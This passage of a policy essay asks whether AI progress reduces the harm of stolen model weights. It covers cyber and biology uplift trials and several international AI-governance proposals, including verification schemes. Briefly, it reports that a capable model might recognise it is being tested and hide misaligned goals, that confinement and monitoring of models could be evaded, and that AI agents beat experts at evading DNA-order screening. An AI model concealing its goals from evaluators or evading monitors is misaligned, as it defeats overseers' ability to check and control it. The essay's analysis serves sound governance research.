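Getting everyone else to act is harder. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Haigh told organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, and to take offline any old systems they cannot scan, patch or monitor effectively. He acknowledged that none of this advice was new. An organisation that has ignored it for years will not become safer because a better model exists elsewhere, and a criminal group with an older stolen model will look for such organisations.

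A stolen copy may also become more capable after the theft. AISI found that recent models would probably keep doing better on its ranges if given more than 100 million tokens per attempt, the most it allowed. Toner warns that new techniques could suddenly make models much better at hacking after they have already spread. A thief can use such techniques without retraining the model, so defenders who tested their network against a stolen model would have to retest the network.

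### Help with biological weapons

AI models do very well on written tests of biology. In December 2025, AISI reported that they outperformed experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Written tests don't measure whether the models help a novice carry out the lab work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory. Of 153 participants with little laboratory experience, 77 were randomly given access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks modelling the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

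Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks, so the groups did not differ meaningfully. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8 per cent succeeded, against 55.3 per cent) and got further through most of the intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

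The trial used models from mid-2025 with their safety classifiers switched off, so it approximates how much a copy stolen that summer would have helped a novice. Such a copy probably would not have helped much, but so few people finished the tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the researchers would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and they warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

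AI helps novices much more with tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that it multiplied their odds of a correct answer by 4.16, raising accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. A state programme or a well-organised terrorist group could recruit such people, so a trial with novices may be weak evidence of how much AI would help the thieves who matter most.

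There is little evidence on newer models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with help from either Kimi K3 or Beam, a new model from the company Reflection. It concluded that neither model helped the novices materially. The sample was small, one result was an outlier and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, so this finding offers little reassurance. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

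If a stolen model can give serious help with a weapon, newer models may not be able to provide an adequate defence. Pilz and colleagues count biotechnology among the fields that may strongly favour the attacker, and point out that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. An attacker also needs to succeed only once, while a cure has to go through human trials, be manufactured and reach patients, which can take years.

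Some biological defences can be ready before anyone knows which disease to expect. Toner mentions stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring, vaccines that work against many strains and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Most of these need money and time far more than they need a better AI model, and governments could start on them just as well under a fixed cap. Screening may become less effective, since the biosecurity review reports that AI agents beat the median human expert at evading it in tests.

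A ceiling on training compute would also not cover some dangerous biological tools. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3, a language model from the same year. Specialised models that need so little compute would be legal under almost any ceiling, and many groups could train one without stealing anything.

### Which thefts become less harmful

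Continued AI progress protects best against a state that wants a lasting lead from a stolen model, provided its rivals have newer models and use them. It also helps, somewhat less reliably, against break-ins at organisations that keep their systems up to date, because better models can find the remaining flaws before the stolen one does. It does very little for organisations that never install the fixes. A stolen model that can really help someone make a biological weapon stays just as dangerous, at least until physical defences are in place. So does one that can carry out AI research by itself, unless lawful developers can use their own progress to contain what it builds.

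For these last two uses, a fixed cap has an advantage if governments set it low enough. If no lawful model can give serious help with a weapon or improve itself without skilled staff, there is none for a thief to steal, although a covert project might still build one. Above that level, the dangerous model exists whether the cap is fixed or rising, and a rising cap at least improves some of the defenders' tools. The parties would therefore need to know before each increase whether the next models will have either ability. For biology, the only large laboratory trial used models that are now well over a year old.

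## One international project with exclusive rights to the frontier

Diplomats first argued over a joint project in 1946, when the subject was atomic energy.

### The atomic precedent

In March 1946 the US State Department published the Acheson-Lilienthal report. A board of consultants under David Lilienthal wrote it for a committee chaired by Dean Acheson, the department's second-ranking official. Much of the thinking came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium mines and run every plant able to make material for a bomb. Countries would keep the less dangerous work, such as doing research with small reactors and producing medical isotopes.

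The consultants had considered a simpler treaty, under which countries would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. They rejected it mainly because a civilian atomic industry takes a country most of the way to a weapon. Inspectors would have had to guess what the owner of a legal plant meant to do with it later. If only the authority could run such plants, finding one under national control would prove a violation, whatever its owner intended.

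They also worried that able scientists would not want to spend their careers as policemen, and that inspectors who did no research of their own would miss new routes to a bomb. An authority with its own laboratories could attract good people, who would know at least as much as anyone trying to evade them.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. His version added punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto and let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and it refused to give up its veto. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949,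 after years of help from spies in the American programme.

The consultants' case for an authority that does its own development carries over to AI fairly well. But they had no equivalent of the theft argument, because plutonium stolen in 1946 would have made as good a bomb in 1966, whatever the authority had invented since. Stealing plutonium also leaves a shortfall that an accountant can find, whereas copying a file leaves the original in place. The precedent therefore supports joint development as a way to make inspection work, but offers no evidence that it makes stolen goods less useful.

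### What "CERN for AI" can mean

People often call a joint AI project a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The name does not specify whether anyone else may build frontier models, which states belong, or whether the project builds such models or only studies how to make them safe.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, has used the phrase "CERN for AI" for an organisation in which many countries and companies pool resources to develop civilian AI. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, uses it for a European-led institute that would give Europe a place at the frontier. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes other versions that would only do safety research or only build AI for good causes. His own version would train frontier models, and he thinks CERN is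 a poor comparison for it. Hostile countries can work together on particle physics because the results have little military use, which is not true of frontier AI.

CERN has a kind of monopoly because hardly anyone else can afford an accelerator that size, but no treaty forbids others from building one. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of mid-sized economies that would also lack exclusive rights. It would compete with the American and Chinese developers without limiting what they may build. Nobody would control when the frontier advances, so competition would determine how quickly a stolen model became outdated. The partnership would also give thieves another developer to steal from.

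A high-security virus laboratory may be a better comparison than CERN for a project that holds dangerous models and lets nobody else make them. *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) looks to such laboratories for rules on how to run an international AI project.

### MAGIC

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the strictest monopoly. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the work people do.) A consortium open to every country would build frontier models, and nobody else in the world could train a model above a set amount of compute. The suggested limit was 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Belfield estimates GPT-4's training used.

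Member states would make cloud companies refuse larger jobs. They would also track advanced chips and block their export to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

The project needs a developer as well as inspectors for the same reason as in 1946, which is that inspectors alone would come too late. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that a model can acquire dangerous abilities during training, before any auditor tests the finished model. Someone inside the project has to monitor the training run and be able to stop it.

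The consortium would work at a single isolated site, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. The paper also allows for a network of fewer than ten laboratories instead, each with its own scientific direction. A network would probably produce a wider range of ideas about safety but would be harder to guard. Staff would face background checks and possible imprisonment for leaks, and could not move to similar projects afterwards.

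The consortium would start with models about as capable as the best existing ones and try to make them provably safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly move on to more capable models, and if it failed, it would stop and wait for new evidence. The pace of the frontier would therefore depend on judging whether a model has been proven safe, and Hausenloy and colleagues give no rule for who makes that judgement. They expect the first products to be narrow scientific tools, with general-purpose systems coming later.

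Suppose a spy copies the consortium's first model, trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the safety research goes well, the consortium soon has a better model and the copy falls behind, as expected under the theft argument. If the research stalls, the consortium does not improve its model, and the thief is no worse off than under a fixed cap. A thief might even do best against a careful consortium, because it would stop when it understood its model too poorly to improve it.

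The thief would also have twenty times the training compute that any company, hospital or university outside the consortium may use. The consortium's newer models help these outsiders only if it lets them use the models or uses them on their behalf. An exclusive project thus creates two lawful frontiers, its own and a much lower one for everyone else, so a stolen model can fall behind the consortium's models and still be far ahead of anything outsiders may build.

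The lower frontier would be hard to maintain. Hausenloy and colleagues would reduce the compute limit over time to offset better methods. If methods improve tenfold a year, the limit has to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²¹ FLOP within three years. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, took about twice that much compute to train, and Belfield puts the cost at roughly $50,000. Inspectors could not realistically find every training run of that size. A ban on outside research at the frontier would presumably slow the improvement in methods, but even a threefold gain each year would bring the limit down to 10²¹ FLOP in a little over six years.

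Methods can also leak from the consortium itself. Its safety research might find ways to get the same capability from much smaller models that are as opaque as today's. The paper warns that anyone who applied those techniques to the largest models could make them much more capable, so it recommends thoroughly vetting research before scientists see it, including those from member countries. A thief who already has an older model could gain more from such a leak than from stealing weights again.

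### Where other proposals draw the line

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares MAGIC with two other plans for a joint laboratory. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty adds an upper limit that binds even the laboratory. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) replaces compute limits with levels of risk.

| Proposal | Other developers | Joint laboratory only | Forbidden to everyone |
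|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Up to 10²⁴ FLOP | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | No fixed figure |
| Bilge | Up to 10²³ FLOP | 10²³ to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Negligible risk freely, manageable risk with a licence | Tolerable risk | Unacceptable risk, until adequate safeguards exist |

Bilge's laboratory could use only a quarter more compute than GPT-4 used. Its models would still improve as its methods did, but not by getting bigger unless the parties changed the limit. This design therefore has much the same weakness as a fixed cap when used as a response to theft.

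In the plan by Cass-Beggs and colleagues, a political council decides how much risk is acceptable and a scientific commission assesses how risky each kind of model is. The frontier can therefore move either because politicians accept more risk or because scientists find that a model is safer than they had thought. If scientists disagree, regulators would use the most cautious reasonable estimate. As an example of a risk standard, the paper cites nuclear power, where regulators typically require the chance of severe reactor core damage to be below one in 10,000 a year.

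Nobody can yet estimate the risk from an AI model anywhere near that precisely. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's AISI as saying that its tests cannot "act as a 'certification' function". A council that followed the most cautious estimate would probably put many new frontier models in the forbidden class, at least at first.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues consider two cases. If AI advances slowly and safety research goes well, companies can build almost everything under licence, and few models are exclusive to the joint laboratory. A stolen model then soon becomes ordinary. If AI advances quickly and nobody can reliably control it, many of the most advanced models have to stay inside the laboratory, which itself holds back from the most powerful ones. A model stolen in this case keeps its value and is far more dangerous.

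Unlike compute limits, levels of risk do not have to be renegotiated when better methods make a small model dangerous. The model moves into a stricter class once someone notices the danger. Developers who need a licence might also have to show that they can protect their weights from determined attackers, which few could do today.

### Intelsat for AGI

The most detailed plan is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which comes with a draft treaty in plain English. Its author presents the plan as a work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The plan is modeled on Intelsat, which a small group of mostly Western countries founded in 1964 to own and run communications satellites. Other countries bought in later, and the United States began with a majority of the votes. Like Intelsat, the AI project would start under interim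 rules, with a permanent settlement due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner.

The project would have nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the chip supply chain. Other countries and very large companies could join by buying shares. The project would hire one or more existing companies to build the models. To guard against an American takeover, the plan spreads the data centres and the encrypted weights among the founders.

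Votes are allocated according to shares. The United States holds 52 per cent, the other eight founders together hold 15 per cent, and countries that respect the treaty hold 10 per cent. The remaining 23 per cent is for sale. Most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has by itself. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, need two thirds of the vote.

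The founders together have 67 per cent, barely more than the two thirds needed for major decisions, so the United States appears to need all of them or some votes from elsewhere. But companies that buy shares get no votes. If companies bought all 23 per cent and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 out of 77, or 67.5 per cent, and could take major decisions alone. The main text prevents this by also requiring the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The draft treaty in the appendix omits this condition, which a real agreement would have to restore.

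Members could train models above 10²⁷ FLOP only with the organisation's approval. This limit on training outside the project is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's, and the organisation may change it as methods improve. The draft treaty does not list such a change among the major decisions, so the United States could apparently make it alone. The project's own pace would need somewhat broader consent, because two thirds of the votes must agree on a policy that ties larger models to stronger safeguards.

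Outsiders who train above the line must also let overseers check that they are not giving the model the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. This helps against theft, because a model that can build its own successors is one of the few kinds that stay just as dangerous as they age. If the overseers' tests worked, a thief could not steal such a model from a licensed developer.

The project would eventually build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. But the project would be far enough ahead of everyone else to slow down at dangerous moments, and even a pause of a few months could be very valuable.

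Whether the project can safely pause depends on whose model the thief has. Suppose the project has ten times the effective compute of the best licensed developer. A thief who copies that developer's model and doubles its effective compute every year needs more than three years to catch up, even if the project makes no progress in that time. If the thief increases it tenfold every year, catching up takes one year. A three-month pause is safe in both cases.

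A thief with a copy of the project's model starts level with the project and uses the same three months to get ahead, by a factor of 1.2 at the slower rate and 1.8 at the faster one. The project would then have to choose between pausing and keeping its lead, as companies in a race do. The plan deals with this by defining a secure model as one that nobody can steal even with a state-level cyberattack, a standard that RAND thought out of reach in 2024. Forethought expects a government-backed project to protect its weights better than private companies do, but says that involving more countries could make security harder than in a project run by the United States alone.

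Its author has since become less sure that the world needs such a project. A footnote in the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, explains that the author now thinks it more likely that AI's ability to improve its own software will have fairly muted effects, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make AI do what people want. The original version already listed bureaucracy, bad decisions and the concentration of power as reasons for hesitation. The author does not currently plan to develop the idea further.

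If self-improvement turns out to be muted, a thief would fall behind more reliably, because the stolen model would be less able to improve itself. There would also be less need for a monopoly.

### Whether China belongs inside

The Baruch Plan failed because the Soviet Union would not join on American terms. Some advocates of a joint AI project do not think the rival should join at all. Belfield calls a project between the United States and China "neither feasible nor desirable", largely because the risk of espionage and model theft would be too high.

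He proposes a partnership of the US government, allied democracies and the leading Western companies. His model is the F-35 fighter program, which he admits is notorious for delays and overspending. The United States developed the plane with allies who shared the cost and got access according to what they paid. In the partnership, the US government would make the main decisions after informing or consulting the others, who could complain or leave. Their bargaining power comes mostly from what they could withhold, such as Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chips.

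The partnership would first train one frontier model as a trial. If that went well, members would decide every one to two years whether to pay for the next generation. Belfield thinks the largest training run in 2030 could be 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, which he dates to 2022. That is growth of about 3.2 times a year, not counting better methods. If the partnership kept up with this trend, stolen models would quickly become outdated.

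Unlike MAGIC, the partnership would not ban private developers from the frontier. Chipmakers would sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. When the next generation arrived, the partnership could pass its old chips on to licensed companies and agencies in member countries. Those companies' models would also keep improving, roughly one generation of chips behind the partnership's, so a model stolen from one of them would lose value too.

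The partnership could slow its own progress, but it could not cap China's, because China would remain outside with its own developers and whatever chips it could make or smuggle. As a response to Chinese theft, the design therefore relies on keeping advanced chips scarce in China. That may work for some years, if Liang's remarks about DeepSeek's chip shortage are a fair guide. Belfield himself says the plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms made huge concentrations of chips unnecessary.

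Shutting China out also gives it more reason to steal. Belfield argues that a state that cannot win the race must accept American dominance, reach an agreement or turn to coercion, which could include espionage and cyberattacks. He hopes to calm China's fears by sharing some test results and perhaps allowing inspections. He also thinks a project that included allies would look less threatening, because a single leader could not secretly use it for a surprise attack.

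Working with allies does not fully protect a project against spies. Klaus Fuchs, whom Belfield considers perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, was a German refugee with British citizenship. Belfield would put the computers in the United States under American security. Even so, he considers an allied project less secure than a purely American one, though more secure than a private one. He prefers the allied project mainly because he expects it to be safer, more legitimate and less threatening to others.

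Hausenloy and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of membership. They suggest that the United States and China could lead the effort together, and they want every country to be able to join, because each country that stays out weakens the ban. They acknowledge that open membership conflicts with security, so under their plan many countries would observe the ban and share the benefits, but only a small group of vetted scientists would see the most advanced research.

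Forethought's plan lies between these two. China could buy in as an ordinary member but not as a founder, on the assumption that the United States would refuse anything more. Taiwan is not a founder either, despite its chip industry, because that would make it easier for China to join.

If the purpose is to make stolen models outdated, the case for including China is stronger than Belfield allows. China is among the states most able to steal a frontier model and develop it further, and a ceiling can slow its lawful developers only if China agrees to it. But a promise to share benefits may not be enough to persuade it. Under MAGIC's split, China would give up its own frontier models for a share of what the laboratory produced, with no guarantee that its scientists would see the research. Under Forethought's voting rules, it would also have to accept an American majority. The Soviet Union refused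 a similar bargain in 1946, when it had no bomb to give up, and China would have more to give up because it already has an AI industry.

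## A ceiling on AI capability raised in agreed steps

Governments unwilling to develop AI together might still agree on how capable each other's AI may become. In *AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China do this through an agreement called Plan A. Their companies keep training models separately, under a shared capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same time and rate. Unlike in Forethought's project, China does not have to accept an American majority. Neither country gives up its own models, but each must let the other's inspectors into its data centres.

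### Finding the chips and watching them

Plan A starts with chips because they are hard to make and, in large numbers, hard to hide. Only a few companies, including Nvidia and Huawei, design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories can produce them. The two governments would order the factories to sell only to licensed customers, and auditors on site would check where the chips went. Most chips already in use are in data centres that draw as much power as a power plant supplies. Investigators would trace most of the others through sales records. According to Alexander, the project estimates that this search would find 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

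These chips would then move to licensed sites that the other country's auditors can enter. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, one of the scenario's supplements, lets research data centres train new models but restricts inference data centres to running models from an approved list. Any training run in an inference data centre is therefore a violation, whatever its size or purpose, much as a uranium plant under national control would have been under the 1946 plan.

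The equipment for checking all this is partly ready. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists what inspectors can verify now or soon, including how much computing power a site has, roughly where it is, and how the operator divides it between training and serving users. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every wire that carries information in or out of a data centre. The taps would record a hash of the data, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the data later. An auditor could then demand the original data, check it against the hash, and have a separate facility examine it without exposing the owner's secrets. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a related system that can trace each pass of data through a model to a particular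 machine and time. To guard against cheating, it also repeats computations on different machines and wipes memory.

Alexander expects the full monitoring system to take one or two years to build. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, puts the cost at a few billion dollars at first and perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent of the price of each new data centre. The system would still have gaps. One reader of the plan pointed to a footnote in which the team admits that a cheat could hide research inside the traffic that auditors monitor.

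### How the ceiling moves in the scenario

In the scenario, the two governments ban large-scale AI research for about six months in 2029 and have the inspection system running in 2030. From the early 2030s, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek train better models each year under the rising ceiling. Other countries join as observers with little say and follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth. Each country regulates its own companies, so there is no world regulator.

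The ceiling stops rising in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the best human experts. The team chose this level because it hopes to keep the models safe by confining them to their data centres with guards, other AI systems and restricted networks. It does not expect anyone to have solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably share or follow human intentions, by then. Alexander thinks confinement could work for models as clever as the best people but not for superintelligence. Vast numbers of these models would then help with alignment research, and around 2040 the governments would let development continue. If the research had failed, they could extend the pause indefinitely.

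MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), would stop dangerous advances now, keep today's safe applications and let development resume only once it no longer carries these risks. Plan A, by contrast, would let development continue until it reaches a level that the governments consider too dangerous to pass.

Raising the ceiling has a drawback if the agreement later collapses. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the world might by then have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power, so a renewed race would go faster than the one the agreement stopped. His team wants the United States and China to be able to destroy each other's new data centres, either through remote kill switches or by building them abroad, where an attack would be less likely to start a war. American data centres might go in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Destroying them would remove the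 extra chips but would not affect a model that a spy had already copied.

### Converting between compute and capability

A capability ceiling can rise while the matching limit on training compute falls, because better methods reach the same capability with less compute. Like MAGIC's limit, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP has to shrink every year to hold capability constant. After three years, it would be 10²⁴ / 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, if methods became three times as efficient each year. It would be about 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP if they became six times as efficient each year, the main estimate by Ho and colleagues.

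Now let the parties raise the ceiling as well. If they allow effective compute to grow by a factor r each year and methods improve by a factor m, the limit on actual operations after t years is

C(t) = C(0) × (r / m)^t

The table gives this limit after three years, starting from 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Growth allowed in effective compute | Methods improve 3× a year | Methods improve 6× a year |
|---|---|---|
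| None | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²¹ |
| 2× a year | 3.0 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 4× a year | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 × 10²³ |

The compute limit falls in five of the six cases, including two in which the permitted frontier doubles every year. If methods improved sixfold, a fourfold yearly rise in capability, measured in effective compute, would still require cutting the limit by about 70 per cent.

The governments would have to know m to use this formula, and researchers' estimates of it differ several-fold. Errors also compound. If the parties plan for a threefold improvement each year and the true figure is six, models after three years will have eight times the effective compute that the parties meant to allow. They would therefore need to test new models and adjust the compute limit as they went. This would be politically awkward, because a company that had just built a data centre would be allowed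 to use less of it for any one model each year.

Plan A keeps m small by favoring bigger training runs over better methods. If methods improved by a factor of only 1.5 each year while effective compute grew fourfold each year, the limit on operations would rise nineteenfold in three years.

### Can governments slow down ideas?

Critics doubt that governments can hold back algorithms nearly as well as they can control chips. In an online discussion the AI Futures Project held after publishing the scenario, one reader argued that researchers would probably find and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. He wanted criminal penalties for spreading advanced AI research, and cited American controls on military radar as evidence that such rules can last. The team replied that Plan A already includes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress, and that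 banning researchers from talking to each other would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether a model was safe. The team was open to a stricter version if governments ever had the will to carry it out.

The team's answer relies partly on open research, since a company gains less from a discovery that its rivals can read at once. But as another reader objected, a company still benefits from being first. One member of the team has since accepted on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress has to come from regulation.

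A third critic described how that regulation might work in practice. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about training data that makes its model smoother to use. Academics suspect the model has also become more capable. The American regulator has 200 staff and a backlog of complaints about bias, persuasion and an offshore data centre's harm to fish. By the time it raises the matter with its Indian counterpart, companies in Europe and America have copied the technique. Nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over a slightly better model, so everyone lets it pass. The critic guessed that such regulation could slow algorithmic progress by a factor of two at most.

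If he is right, m would fall from perhaps six to around two and a half, with the slowdown measured in powers of ten. The compute limit could then rise under a fourfold ceiling, though much less steeply than in the team's version. Other readers proposed restricting the supply of chips instead and letting algorithms advance, which one of them thought might delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years. The team prefers growth through chips because governments can destroy chips if the agreement fails, but nobody can undo the discovery of a better algorithm.

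One reader suggested that the governments' top priority should be to monitor how much computing power frontier models need, and that they should treat any sharp drop as the plan's main warning sign. That seems sensible, because every other part of Plan A depends on frontier models needing a lot of computing power.

### What a project on the hidden chips could do

The remaining 1.5 per cent could still be a large number of chips. In the scenario's branch about a covert Chinese project, that project has computing power equal to about 500,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a common unit. The world has about 200 million of these units at the start of 2029, and roughly half are used for AI research. The hidden stock would be 1.5 per cent of China's chips if China owned about a sixth of the world total.

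Alexander reports that a covert project would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, and gain a decisive advantage from it. One reader doubted this because in another branch, where nobody slows down, superintelligence arrives in 2031, only about a year after Plan A begins. He asked why the covert project would need more than ten years to do one year's work. The team answered that computing power drives progress and the project would have far too little of it.

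A rough calculation shows how much the decade depends on leaks. The lawful side has 200 times as many research chips as a covert project. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* guesses that 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would reach covert projects if research were public, 47 per cent if auditors released only redacted reports, and 14 per cent if researchers had to stay inside the data centre. If these are shares of each year's improvement measured in powers of ten, and methods improve threefold a year, then a 67 per cent leak improves the covert project's methods 2.1 times a year. At that rate, it makes up the 200-fold chip shortage in about seven years.

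| Share of progress that leaks | Years to make up the shortage, methods improving 3× a year | The same, methods improving 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 7 | 20 |
| 47% | 10 | 28 |
| 14% | 34 | 93 |

These figures are the number of years until the hidden chips could do as much effective work as all the world's research chips did in 2029. The project's own discoveries would shorten that time. Chip failures would lengthen it, since AI chips last only about five years, according to one reader, and inspection of the factories would make them hard to replace. With open research, more than a decade is plausible if governments slow algorithmic progress, but looks optimistic if they don't.

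The estimate of a decade probably assumes that the project has no stolen weights. When the team explained why the project would be slow, it discussed chips and leaked algorithms but did not mention stolen weights. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* makes protection of weights against hostile states a basic requirement, and warns that a leak "would greatly accelerate covert projects". If the estimate already allowed for stolen models, a leak would not speed up the project much.

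How much time a theft saves depends on when it happens. Suppose a lawful company trains a model in three months on ten million H100 equivalents. A project with 500,000 would need five years to repeat the run, even with the same data and methods. Stealing the weights saves those five years. In the early 2030s, when models are still well below the best human experts, the thief would still have much development left to do after the theft.

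A theft during the pause would be much worse. The reader who questioned the timeline understood the covert branch to mean that the project matches the best human experts in 2043 and builds superintelligence in 2044, and the team's reply did not dispute those dates. Lawful companies match the best experts in the mid-2030s and stop there. If a spy copied one of their models in 2036, the covert project would reach that level seven years early. Building superintelligence might still take only one more year, but it would probably take longer because the project would lack seven years of leaked improvements. However, the project could use copies of the stolen model as researchers. If each copy needed a hundred chips, it could run 5,000 of them around the clock. Even if they needed three years, they would finish in 2039, before the lawful pause ends.

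The thief would also no longer need its chips to last a decade. The reassuring estimate therefore holds only while the weights stay secret. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* says that protecting the weights will probably become necessary once models match top experts.

### What could trigger a step

The governments need a rule for deciding when to raise the ceiling. Under the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, they agree on a schedule of capabilities, including which are too dangerous and when a risk is worth taking. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in great detail how to make computing power visible but contains no decision procedures. This gap is serious because people can manipulate any of the obvious rules.

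If the ceiling rises on fixed dates, nobody can delay an increase to win a concession. But companies can save up finished ideas until it rises. One reader predicted that researchers would work privately through any pause and that progress would jump when it ended. A thief can also time a break-in for just after an increase, when a stolen copy will keep its value longest. And reaching a scheduled date doesn't show that the next models are safe.

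A safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough to build or release, could supply that information. The company that knows the model best would write it, and would make money if the governments accepted it. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* would have rival companies and independent experts check the work, though it admits that companies under public scrutiny might avoid research that could embarrass them. Kokotajlo raises the harder problem that a capable model with the wrong goals might realise it was being tested and hide those goals until it no longer needed to. The most dangerous model could then have an excellent safety case. A government that wanted delay for other reasons could also keep asking for more evidence, and its bad faith would be hard to prove.

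If every step needs the consent of both governments, either can keep the ceiling where it is. A government whose companies are behind can refuse in order to give them time to catch up, and it might also demand something unrelated, such as lower tariffs, in return for its consent. A government that secretly holds a stolen model has the strongest motive to refuse, because its refusal looks like caution and each month of delay brings its copy closer to the most capable lawful models.

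The governments could also agree to act when they detect a theft. They could raise the ceiling so that lawful models become more capable than the stolen copy, but then a country that wants faster progress has a reason to let its own weights leak, or to invent a theft. If they instead freeze the ceiling until security improves, a country with a covert project can hold everyone else back by getting caught stealing. Either rule would also take effect late, because the best spies go unnoticed for years.

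A short freeze is a safer response to theft than raising the ceiling, because raising it while the intruder is still inside the network gives the intruder a better model to steal. The freeze should have an end date so that nobody can use repeated thefts to stop progress permanently. For ordinary steps, the governments might do best to set a fixed date on which both must decide, publish their reasons and show that the companies concerned have passed a security inspection. A government could still refuse, but it would have to defend each refusal in public. These measures would make it easier to notice a government stalling to benefit a covert project, though they would not expose the project itself.

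### Too slow and too fast

Alexander argues that the ceiling should not rise too slowly, partly because arms control agreements tend to collapse. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but the two countries fell out over Ukraine and the last treaty expired in 2026. By his count, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Chips and methods also keep improving, until a university could train what once took a data centre the size of a city. One reader estimated that a system costing a billion dollars at the start of a five-year pause would cost one to ten million at the end. At that point inspectors could no longer find everyone able to build one. Alexander concludes that the parties should get what they want from the agreement within a decade or two.

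The argument about theft also applies to hidden chips. The team thinks a covert project with 100,000 chips gains little strategic advantage while lawful AI keeps advancing, but might gain a lot during a long ban.

Safety research also limits how fast the ceiling can rise. Kokotajlo expects that companies will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence to reassess, or even to restart training with a different design. He thinks a few months would be nowhere near enough for this work, and that human researchers alone might not finish it in a decade. A billion trustworthy AI researchers working a hundred times faster than people might finish it in a few years. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if governments adopt Plan A.

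These estimates leave a narrow range of safe speeds if nobody steals a model, because a covert project needs more than ten years and alignment research perhaps five to ten. If somebody steals a model during the pause, the covert project may need only one to four years, which is less than the estimate for alignment research, so no pace is safe.

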